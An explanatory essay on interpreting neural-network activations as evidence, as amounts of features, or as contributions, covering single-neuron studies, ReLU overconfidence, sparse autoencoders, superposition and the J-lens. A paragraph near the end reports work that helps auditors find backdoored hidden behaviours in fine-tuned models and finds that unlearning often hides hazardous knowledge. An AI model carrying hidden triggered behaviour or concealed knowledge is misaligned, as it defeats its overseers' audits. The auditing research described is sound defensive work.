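If firing is evidence, someone who could see only one neuron's impulses (spikes) should be able to make some of the judgements the animal makes. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998) reviews experiments that measured how well this can be done. It treats the number of spikes as the neuron's confidence rating. An imaginary observer picks a minimum count, or criterion, and reports a stimulus whenever the neuron reaches it. For one cell in a cat's retina, an observer with a criterion of one spike would report a flash of light on almost every trial, whether or not there was one. With a criterion of nine, the observer would report few flashes and give almost no false alarms.

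Plotting correct reports against false alarms for every criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 0.5 if the counts are the same with and without the stimulus, and 1 if they never overlap. This area equals the proportion of correct answers the observer would give when choosing which of two intervals contained the stimulus, so researchers can compare it with an animal's score on the same task.

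Newsome and colleagues did this with monkeys that watched a field of moving dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions and the rest moved at random, and the monkey indicated the direction with an eye movement. They recorded from one neuron at a time in MT, a motion-sensitive area, and matched the position, speed and direction of the dots to those that the neuron responded to most strongly. Across 216 experiments with three monkeys, the proportion of dots that had to move together for the neuron's responses to distinguish the two directions reliably was on average about the same as the proportion the monkey needed. Some neurons were much less sensitive than the monkey and some were more sensitive.

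This shows that the evidence was available in single neurons. To find out whether the monkey used it, Britten and colleagues compared the neuron's spike count with the monkey's choice over repeated showings of the same weak stimulus, where both varied. The count predicted the choice 56% of the time for an average neuron and about 70% for the best, against 50% by chance. A sensory fibre in a human hand gave a much closer match. Over 30 presentations of the same tiny indentation of the skin, the fibre fired on 17 and the person felt it on 16, and the two disagreed only once. Parker and Newsome knew of no other example so clear. In the creases of the palm, by contrast, a fibre could be about ten times as sensitive as the person, who apparently could not use the evidence it carried.

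It may seem odd that a monkey with a great many neurons does no better than one of them. Part of the explanation is that neurons share noise. If N neurons each have noise variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² [1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)].

Averaging 100 neurons with independent noise would reduce the standard deviation to 10% of a single neuron's. With a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 neurons reduces it only to 33%, and averaging a million would reduce it to 32%. The four studies of visual cortex that Parker and Newsome found mostly reported correlations between 0.05 and 0.20. A brain could in principle estimate the shared noise and subtract it, as the filter does in Haufe's example, but Parker and Newsome called this proposal entirely hypothetical. A simulation matched the monkeys' performance best when it averaged at least 70 to 100 neurons, including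 many insensitive ones, and added more noise at the decision stage.

These experiments support the general claim that a higher count is better evidence. They cannot show that the count is a log-odds, because an ROC curve depends only on the order of the counts and would be the same if every count were squared. They also cannot separate certainty from amount, because adding coherent dots both strengthened the motion and made the correct answer more certain.

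### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumed that both groups of inputs have the same covariance. Suppose a single measurement x has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is present, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when it is absent. With even priors, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the log-odds are −0.375x² + 2x − 1.31. The probability that the feature is present rises to 0.80 at x = 2.67, then falls to 0.06 at x = 6, which is four standard deviations from the mean for "present" but only three from the mean for "absent". The output of a unit that adds a bias to a weighted input can only keep rising, so it would be highest at large x, where the feature is almost certainly absent. Several units together can approximate the curve, but then no single unit's activation measures the evidence.

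Cues that depend on each other cause a different error. Suppose a unit receives the cue that is on in 80% of cases with the feature and 20% without, but receives it by two routes. Naive Bayes adds 1.39 each time and gives a probability of 0.94, although the evidence supports only 0.8. Training all the weights together on labelled examples corrects the total. But it can do so by giving each copy half the weight, ignoring one copy, or giving one too much weight and the other a negative weight. All of these produce the same output, so we cannot infer from an individual weight how much evidence its cue provides.

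Labels also determine which units we can expect to output probabilities. Baum and Wilczek's 1987 paper *Supervised Learning of Probability Distributions by Neural Networks* proposed treating the values of a network's input and output neurons as probabilities and adjusting the weights to make the training data more likely. This is now standard for output units and is called cross-entropy training. If the network outputs probability p, its penalty is −log p when the feature is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. Suppose a proportion q of the inputs resembling x have the feature. The average penalty is then −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q. Training therefore favours accurate probabilities, although Gerstner, in *Statistical classification by deep networks*, says we may read the output as a probability only "under certain conditions". A network with too little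 data or too few units may never reach the minimum.

Training doesn't reward a hidden unit in this way. No label records whether its feature was present, and it may not have a feature that anyone could label. The scale of its activation is also arbitrary. If we double a ReLU unit's weights and bias and halve the weights that carry its activation to the next layer, the network computes the same function. But the unit's response to m = (2, 1) in the worked example would go from 2.5 to 5, and a reader who took it as log-odds would raise the probability from 0.92 to 0.993. At best, a hidden activation is log-odds up to an unknown scale and offset. Only measurement can show whether a feature in a language model is more likely to be present when the unit's activation is stronger.

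### Inputs far from the data

The probability of 0.999 for the input (4, 2) was correct because we had stipulated that every input came from one of two known distributions. Real networks receive inputs that fit neither distribution. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident about almost any input if we multiply it by a large enough number.

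The proof relies on the fact that, once we know which hidden ReLU units are on and which are off, each class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many on–off combinations, and each applies in one convex region of the input space. If we start at the origin and move outward through an input x, we must therefore eventually enter a region that we never leave. From then on, the score for class k at the input αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. As α grows, the gap between the score of the class with the largest v_k·x and the other scores grows without limit. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total, then gives that class a probability approaching 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same v_k in the outer regions, and Hein and colleagues thought a normally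 trained network would hardly ever break this condition. The same reasoning applies to a hidden ReLU unit, whose activation along such a path usually either grows without limit or drops to zero.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and the group also ran experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and measured its average confidence in the highest-scoring category for various images. They also tried a new training method, ACET, which rewards low confidence on random noise and on the nearby images with the highest confidence they could find.

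| Images | Ordinary training | With ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ordinary training, the network was more confident about noise than about house numbers. ACET largely fixed this without reducing accuracy, but made no difference for photographs that resembled the training set. The theorem also still applied to networks trained with ACET. Reaching 99.9% confidence on noise typically required multiplying the pixel values by 8 with ordinary training and by 45 with ACET.

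The units in a radial basis function network respond to how close the input is to stored examples. Far from all the examples, every unit's activation is near zero and the network gives the classes about equal probability. Dot products have no comparable limit. A log-odds score measures how much better one available hypothesis fits than another, so it can be very large even when both fit badly.

Later work mostly adds something that tracks distance from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. For a final layer with average weights μ, weight covariance Σ and input φ, the log-odds become approximately

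μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Scaling up φ now increases the numerator and the denominator at the same rate, so the ratio approaches a limit. If the weights average (2, 1) and each has a standard deviation of 1, the probability cannot exceed about 0.97, however large φ becomes. Applying this to only the last layer is enough, and doing so doesn't change the classifier's decisions. The proof covers two classes, but experiments with more classes also went well.

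Other ways of measuring uncertainty do not necessarily help. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several more elaborate measures also settle at fixed values far from the training data, including some that combine the outputs of several ReLU networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the training data. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond, uses the word "evidence" for an estimate of how densely the training data cover the region around an input. This estimate falls to zero far from the data. Unlike Barlow's evidence, it measures how much relevant training data the network has had, whichever answer those data favour.

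A network can reach its limiting behaviour without its inputs being extremely far from the data. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) studies networks that take time as an input, so forecasting further ahead means moving away from the data. It found that predictions had already reached their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the last observation.

Transformers are partly protected because they normalise the vector before each MLP. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single normalisation layer anywhere in an infinitely wide trained network keeps its average output bounded for every input. In their experiments with small ReLU networks fitted to simple curves, the outputs of networks without normalisation continued in a straight line beyond the data, while the outputs of those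 with it soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture, because they also showed that a network with normalisation can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that people often overstate the scope of the original theorem, which covers only ReLU networks.

A bounded output can still be badly overconfident, because log-odds of 10 already mean a probability of 0.99995. If an activation is evidence, normalisation also removes information about how strong that evidence is. It would turn (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (4, 2) into the same vector, erasing the difference between roughly even odds and near certainty. In a real residual stream with thousands of dimensions, a feature can still stand out after normalisation if it is large relative to the rest of the vector, but its activation then depends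 on what else the vector contains.

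## The view that an activation measures how much of a feature is present

On the amount view, a larger activation means more of the feature, such as a deeper blue, however certain or uncertain its presence is. Researchers now usually hold this view as part of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reduced the hypothesis to two properties. "Composition as addition" means that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that lengthening a feature's vector represents more of the same feature. An activation vector x is then

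x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …,

where each f is a direction of norm 1 and each a is an amount, usually zero. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, gives the example of a feature for dogs' heads in photographs. Its amount is zero for most photographs and might be large for a photograph with many dogs.

A network can take many nonlinear steps to decide whether something is a dog's head. The hypothesis concerns only how the network stores the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks should favour this format because a unit in the next layer can pick out a feature with a single dot product.

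### How blue and how surely blue

An activation could be large because a patch is very blue or because there is strong evidence that it is blue. Suppose an instrument measures blueness with normally distributed error. It measures 1 for a pale patch in clear light, where the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and 3 for a deep blue patch in fog, where the standard deviation is 3. With even priors, the log-odds that a patch has the measured blueness A rather than none are A²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the error. The log-odds are therefore 12.5 for the pale patch and 0.5 for the deep blue one.

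| Patch | Measured amount | Error | Log-odds that it is blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale, in clear light | 1 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Deep, in fog | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

An activation that tracks amount would be larger for the deep patch, while one that tracks certainty would be larger for the pale patch. We can tell them apart by changing the amount or the certainty without changing the other. If the error in the estimated amount is the same for every input, the estimate and the log-odds rise together, so activations alone cannot distinguish the two.

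Some features are easy to test because it is always clear whether they are present. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit that helps a model count brackets. It takes one value outside a list, another inside a list and a third inside a nested list. The brackets make it equally clear in the last two cases that the text is inside a list, so the difference between those values reflects depth. The paper also points out that showing when a feature activates does not fully explain it. Researchers must also explain why it activates as strongly as it does, or argue that the strength doesn't matter.

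### Superposition and interference

If all feature directions were at right angles to each other, a unit with weights f₁ would measure a₁ exactly, because every other term in the sum would have a dot product of zero with f₁. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n such directions, while the number of directions almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this extra room to represent more features than they have dimensions.

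Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions. They generated artificial features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list of feature values v into a shorter vector h = Wv and then recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). One experiment used five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never kept more features than it had dimensions.

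The ReLU helps because it removes negative interference. If two features point in opposite directions, one makes the other's reading negative, and the ReLU sets that reading to zero. When features are arranged in a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31, so each feature also produces a false positive reading on its neighbours, which a negative bias can remove. Errors remain when several features are active at once, which is why superposition works best for rare features.

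Even with superposition, a network may leave features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes conditions under which a network drops some features even when all are equally important. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such results as a conceptual map, because real networks have complications such as normalisation and attention.

Interference affects measurements of how much of a feature is present, as well as detection of the feature. For example, a unit may be meant to measure the feature f₁ = (1, 0) when there is also a feature f₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

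| Input | True amount of f₁ | Weights f₁ | Weights f₁, bias −1.5, ReLU | Weights (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2f₁ | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2f₂ | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2f₁ + 2f₂ | 2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2 |

With weights f₁ and no bias, the unit outputs 1.2 when f₁ is absent. A bias of −1.5 corrects this to 0, but it also reduces the output for a true amount of 2 to 0.5. Larger weights can correct that reduction for only one amount. With weights of 2.5f₁ and a bias of −3, the unit correctly outputs 0 for the first input and 2 for the second, but it outputs 0.75 for a true amount of 1.5 and 4.5 for a true amount of 3.

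The weights (1, −0.75) measure f₁ correctly in every row because they are at right angles to f₂. Their cosine with f₁ is only 0.8. In Haufe's terms, the weights are the filter for f₁, and f₁ itself is the pattern.

This solution works because there are only two features in two dimensions. If we add a third, f₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), the filter outputs −1.2 for it. The filter then outputs −0.2 for f₁ + f₃, which a ReLU turns into zero, although the amount of f₁ is 1. No other weights give 1 for f₁ and 0 for f₂, so the unit cannot avoid the error. The amount of f₁ may not even be well defined. The vector f₁ + f₃ is (0.4, 0.8), which is also approximately 0.83f₂ + 0.17f₃. The amount of f₁ could therefore be 1 or 0 for the same activation vector, and choosing between them requires a further assumption about which combinations are likely.

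### How a sparse autoencoder estimates amounts

Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are active at once. An SAE's encoder computes an activation for each feature, typically

a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

and its decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild x. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) calls these learned directions latents, to distinguish them from the features that the model really uses. In the example with two features, the decoder directions would be f₁ and f₂, and suitable encoder weights would be (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The encoder thus holds filters and the decoder holds patterns. Researchers usually fix the norm of each decoder direction at 1, which gives the amounts a definite scale.

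Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty. In the standard design of 2023, the penalty is λ times the sum of all the activations, known as an L1 penalty. It encourages the SAE to use few features, but also to understate the ones it uses. If the true amount of a single feature is A and the SAE gives it a, the loss is

(A − a)² + λa,

which is lowest at a = A − λ/2. With λ = 1, a true amount of 1 becomes 0.5, the example that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They call this effect shrinkage. The penalty also favours the wrong answer for f₁ + f₃, because the true amounts add up to 2 and the false ones, 0.83 and 0.17, add up to 1.

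To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, the group calculated how far the reconstructions fell short on average, on a scale where 1 means no bias and lower values mean more shrinkage. In one layer of the language model Gemma-7B, the value was 0.77 for a standard SAE that used about 10 features per token and 0.87 for one that used about 46.

An encoder can also get amounts wrong because it computes them in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) contrasts this with classical sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of features separately for each vector.

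### Separating presence from amount

Gated SAEs, proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, address shrinkage by giving the encoder two outputs per feature. One indicates whether the feature is present, and the other estimates its amount. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, so it doesn't push the estimated amount down. Gated SAEs had almost no shrinkage in the two smaller language models where the group plotted it. They also typically needed half as many active features as standard SAEs for a comparable reconstruction.

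Removing shrinkage explained only a small part of that improvement. When the group kept a standard SAE's directions and corrected only its amounts, most of the gap remained, so Gated SAEs must also have learned better directions. The shrinkage score is an average over whole reconstructions, so it can be 1 even when the amounts are too high for some features and too low for others.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which achieve the same separation with a threshold θ. The activation is zero if the pre-activation z is below θ, and z itself if it is above. With weights f₁ and θ = 1.5, the false reading of 1.2 becomes zero and the true amount of 2 stays at 2. The training penalty counts the active features, regardless of their size. A tiny change in θ usually leaves this count unchanged, which gives training no slope to follow, so the group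 estimated the slope from pre-activations close to the threshold. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs gave more accurate reconstructions than Gated SAEs with the same number of active features.

A threshold removes false detections but not interference between features that are both present. With weights f₁, the input 2f₁ + 2f₂ still gives an activation of 3.2 instead of 2, so getting the amount right depends on the encoder learning a good filter.

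Neither design measures certainty and amount independently. In a Gated SAE, the two outputs use the same direction and differ only in scale and offset, which makes it equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. Because the presence signal and the amount rise together, neither design could represent the example of the two blue patches, where the larger amount was less certain. Gated SAEs with fully separate directions did slightly worse than those with a shared direction.

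### Whether the amounts are trustworthy

An SAE can correctly measure how much of a feature is present only if it has found the feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right directions, using artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, found 43%.

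When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active features, found 3 of the 3,200 and still reproduced about 67% of the variance. Its activations together approximated each vector fairly well, but almost none of them measured the amount of a true feature.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on real models by comparing ordinary ones with restricted ones, whose directions had to stay close to random starting values or whose encoder or decoder stayed random. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. These results show that good scores on the usual tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features,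 and even weaker evidence that its activations measure how much of each feature is present. They do not show that the ordinary SAEs were wrong.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) observe in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many SAE features make sense only at high activations. One feature responded to explanatory comments in computer code over the top 70% of its activation range, but to a variety of other text below that. A low activation of this feature therefore does not mean that a small amount of code comment is present.

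They then forced every activation to be either 0 or 1. This made the language model's predictions worse when they substituted the reconstructions for the original activations, so the strengths evidently carry useful information. The average binary feature was easier to interpret, but the binary versions also had more features that fired very often, including one that fired on over half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. When the researchers weighted features by how often they fired, the ordinary versions were slightly easier to interpret. They suspect that training had moved the information from weak activations into these frequent features. Some of the information in the strengths is therefore evidently about something other than the named feature.

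Amounts of different features are also hard to compare. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested 512 highly active SAE features from a small language model and selected 129 as relevant to whether a film review was positive. The most relevant feature had an average activation of 0.195, and the seventh most relevant averaged 1.683. The rejected features may represent something other than sentiment, though Enkhbayar treats them as noise or spurious correlations.

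### Features that need several dimensions

Olah wrote the July 2024 note partly in response to Engels and colleagues, who had argued that year that some features need more than one dimension. For example, the days of the week can lie around a circle, with neighbouring days about 51 degrees apart. A unit that reads along the direction for Monday then gives 0.62 for both a full-strength Tuesday and a Monday at 62% strength, so its activation cannot be the amount of Monday in both cases.

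Olah replied that the linear representation hypothesis, properly stated, requires addition and scaling, not one-dimensional features. On the circle, distance from the centre can represent intensity and the angle can represent the day. Each day then behaves like an ordinary direction, so methods that look for a single chosen property still work. Olah thought a continuous feature would be the more natural description if, for example, a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

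Under this definition, scaling still means more of a feature, but a group of units may now represent the amount. Reading the amount from the circle takes at least two units, because a single unit's activation depends on both the distance and the angle. Olah was also not confident that this definition would last, and considered also requiring that a linear function can approximately recover the intensity.

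### When scaling changes more than the amount

The polytope lens, proposed in 2022, directly challenges the view that scaling an activation vector changes only the intensity of the feature it represents. It concerns the regions, or polytopes, that Hein and colleagues used in their proof about overconfidence. A ReLU network computes a different linear function in each region. Lengthening a vector can move it into another region, where different units fire and the same direction may have a different effect. In an experiment by the proposal's supporters, scaling up an image classifier's hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar changed its answer to cheetah.

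Their evidence was mixed. They predicted that meanings would change where a vector crossed many boundaries between regions, but many changes in the answer happened at large scales, where the vector crossed few. In a layer of the language model GPT-2 small, directions they extracted by statistical methods mostly kept one meaning across regions. The supporters concluded that the lens modifies the direction view rather than replacing it, and they were unsure whether it was worth the extra complexity. The cougar result also involved activations far outside their normal range. It shows that intensity as scaling has limits, but not whether the property holds for ordinary inputs.

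This objection applies less to transformers because normalisation removes the overall scale before each MLP. But doubling one feature still changes the neurons' inputs, including the normalised values of the other features. If two features at right angles have amounts 3 and 4, dividing by the norm gives 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the first gives about 0.83 and 0.55, so the second feature's normalised value falls although its amount has not changed.

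### Whether every computation uses features

Lewis Smith, a co-author of the Gated SAE paper, raised a broader objection in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith considers the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent many interesting things as directions, well supported. But Smith thinks the strong version, that such directions are a complete account of what a network represents, is probably false.

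Smith argues that a system can represent something tacitly rather than explicitly, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it has searched 200 moves ahead. The program must store the decision somewhere, but it may have no variable for the reason, in which case there is no amount of the reason to measure.

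Another argument is that an SAE may not learn the same features the model uses. A model that represents three colours and three shapes separately needs six directions, but an SAE with enough latents may learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The activation of "red circle" would then measure a combination of two features that the model represents separately.

A defender of the strong hypothesis could reply that the supposedly missing features exist but haven't been found yet. In the comments on the post, Smith said that a mechanism with a clear function that was hard to describe in terms of directions would be evidence against the hypothesis, but that people could always defend it by defining "feature" more vaguely. Reading a particular activation as an amount requires only the weak hypothesis. Smith's objection therefore limits how much of a network the amount view can explain, but doesn't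 refute the view where it works.

Smith also questions whether an activation has to be an amount of something in the input. A network could keep a counter, as a program might when it repeats a step. The counter's value would be an amount, but it need not correspond to anything in the input, and someone who collected the inputs that made it large might find nothing in common. To interpret it, they would have to know how the rest of the network uses it. Adapting an idea from Wittgenstein, Smith suggests that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network.

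## The view that a unit is defined by what it contributes

For neurons in a transformer, the idea that meaning is use has an exact form. An MLP layer adds

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

to the residual stream, where each a is a neuron's activation and each u is its output vector. Training fixes u, so a neuron can only ever add a longer, shorter or reversed copy of the same vector. On the contribution view, the neuron's meaning lies in that vector and in what it changes later in the network. The input weights only determine when the neuron acts and how strongly. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its residual stream, and a neuron does this only in the contexts that activate it.

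A contribution also has a definite size and sign, which an activation lacks. If we double w_in or flip its sign, and adjust the output vector u to compensate, the activation a changes but the product au stays the same.

### Reading an output vector

To choose its next token, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's output embedding, a stored vector. Softmax turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Because dot products distribute over addition, a neuron with activation a and output vector u adds a(e·u) directly to the score of the token with output embedding e, leaving aside the final normalisation. Researchers can interpret an output vector by calculating e·u for every token and looking at the highest and lowest values.

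A well-known example comes from the 2023 post *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, which examined how GPT-2, an early language model, chooses between " a" and " an" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet written. The researchers took one prompt that called for "an apple" and another that called for "a lemon", replaced parts of the model's activity on the first with the corresponding parts from the second, and measured how far each replacement moved the prediction towards " a". This singled out one neuron. Across a larger set of texts, the model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, until " an" was always the top prediction. The neuron's output vector also had a high dot product with the embedding of " an", which the researchers called its congruence with the token.

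In the comments, Neo, who had worked on the post, explained that they had decided against cosine similarity because a neuron changes a token's logit in proportion to the dot product. To see how the two measures differ, suppose the output embeddings of " an" and " a" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three neurons each have an activation of 1.

| Output vector | Cosine with " an" | Added to score of " an" | Added to score of " a" | Odds of " an" over " a" multiplied by |
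|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| (3, 1) | 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 7.4 |
| (3, 3) | 0.71 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The first neuron's output vector has a cosine of 1 with " an", but the neuron hardly affects the prediction because the vector is short, and cosine ignores length. A high dot product doesn't guarantee an effect either. The neuron in the last row raises both scores equally, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the neuron doesn't affect the choice between the two tokens.

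A neuron's contribution also depends on its activation. A reader pointed out that a neuron with a short output vector can have large input weights, which make its activation larger, and Neo agreed that the post had not really examined the input weights. He suggested multiplying the congruence by the average squared input weight. But this would overcorrect, at least for a neuron whose activation grows in proportion to its input weights. Doubling those weights and halving the output vector would double the proposed score but leave the neuron's contribution unchanged. Multiplying by the norm of the input weights would avoid this, and measuring the activation on real text would be better still.

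Some neurons work through the final normalisation, which the calculation left out. Suppose a neuron's output vector is at right angles to every output embedding. It adds nothing to any score directly, but it lengthens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation shrinks the contributions of everything else. If this halves scores of 4 and 2, the odds between the two tokens fall from 7.4 to 2.7. The ranking stays the same, but the model becomes less confident. A list of the tokens that such a neuron promotes would be close to meaningless. Researchers have found "entropy neurons" that work roughly like this in several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA 2.

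### Effects that pass through later layers

The direct calculation works well for neurons near the end of a model. An earlier neuron may act mainly through later layers, which add their own vectors in response to its output vector. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to include these indirect effects.

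Imagine adding a very small vector to the residual stream at some layer. The later layers are nonlinear, but they respond almost linearly to a small enough change. A matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, therefore gives the resulting change in the final residual stream. Anthropic's researchers calculated this matrix for many token positions in 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later positions, and took the average, J. The J-lens score of a vector u for a token with output embedding e is then, before normalisation,

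e·(Ju).

An older method, the logit lens, skips the later layers and uses e·u. If u = (1, 0) and e = (0, 1), the logit lens gives 0. But if the later layers on average turn (1, 0) into (0.5, 2), the J-lens gives 2, because the vector promotes the token indirectly, through those layers. In the last several layers of the models Anthropic studied, the two methods mostly agreed. In some earlier layers, only the J-lens gave readable results.

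The researchers averaged the Jacobian over prompts to isolate the model's general tendency to output a word. The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes that tendency with the vector's effects specific to that prompt. However, averaging can cancel effects that depend on context. If a vector raises a token's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its J-lens score for that token is zero, even though it has a strong effect in every context.

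Some positions also give very noisy slopes, and the original method gives them the same weight as the rest. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how to combine them. The learned weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. The J-lens has other limits that follow from its basic design. It describes everything in single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take several, and its readings in roughly the first third of a model are mostly uninterpretable.

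Changing a model's activations shows that what the readings pick out affects its output. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and "Soccer" scored highly in the J-lens just before the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the residual stream and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

### What neurons contribute in practice

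Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to reconsider three reasons researchers had given up on neurons. The reasons were that a single neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, that representations seem to change from layer to layer, and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They argue that all three look different once we ask what a neuron adds. They tested their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers.

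The "John" neuron illustrates their answer to the first objection. It activates on both password cracking and the Gospels, which have little in common, so it looks like a confused detector when described by its inputs. But it contributes the same thing in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled across neurons, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

That figure covers only concepts contributed at once, so it excludes a neuron that contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, which it could do by changing sign. The result also depends on what we count as one concept. The program John the Ripper and John the Apostle share little but a name, but a method that describes vectors by tokens will tend to count them as one concept. This is reasonable for predicting the next word, because the same token is correct in both cases. A later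 layer that had to distinguish the two would need other information.

On the second objection, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with needing a J-lens, which corrects for changes between layers, if most layers share one set of directions and only the early layers, or the last few, use different ones. A stable meaning makes the contribution view much more practical because we can describe neurons in different layers with the same vocabulary.

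They concede part of the third objection, since making a model get a fact wrong usually did require changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the model's knowledge was still readable even though it was distributed.

Their companion study tried to use neurons to detect harmful text and steer a model without training anything new. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions of their activations, and J-lens readings of their output vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than similarity search or keyword search did, but usually not as well as trained classifiers. Steering with their output vectors changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

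The contribution view may explain this difference. No single neuron can match a classifier that combines weak evidence from thousands of neurons, but training has already shaped each neuron's output vector to affect the rest of the network. However, the comparison depends on which methods the neurons had to match. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering, so matching a trained method is not always hard.

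Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons before fine-tuning. Some of the models had backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, apparently because fine-tuning reuses functions that the neurons already had. They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model can still contain information that no longer contributes to its answers.

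### Detecting a feature and changing behaviour

A vector that detects a feature well may be a poor choice for changing it, even in a simple linear case. Take the features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) again. The weights (1, −0.75) measure the amount of f₁ correctly because they ignore f₂. Someone who then tried to add f₁ to the network by adding (1, −0.75) would get something else, because

(1, −0.75) = 1.56f₁ − 0.94f₂.

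Adding the filter contributes too much f₁ and removes nearly as much f₂ as the amount of f₁ we meant to add. We need the filter to detect f₁ but the pattern to add it. A neuron detects with its input weights and adds with its output vector, and the two need not correspond to the same feature.

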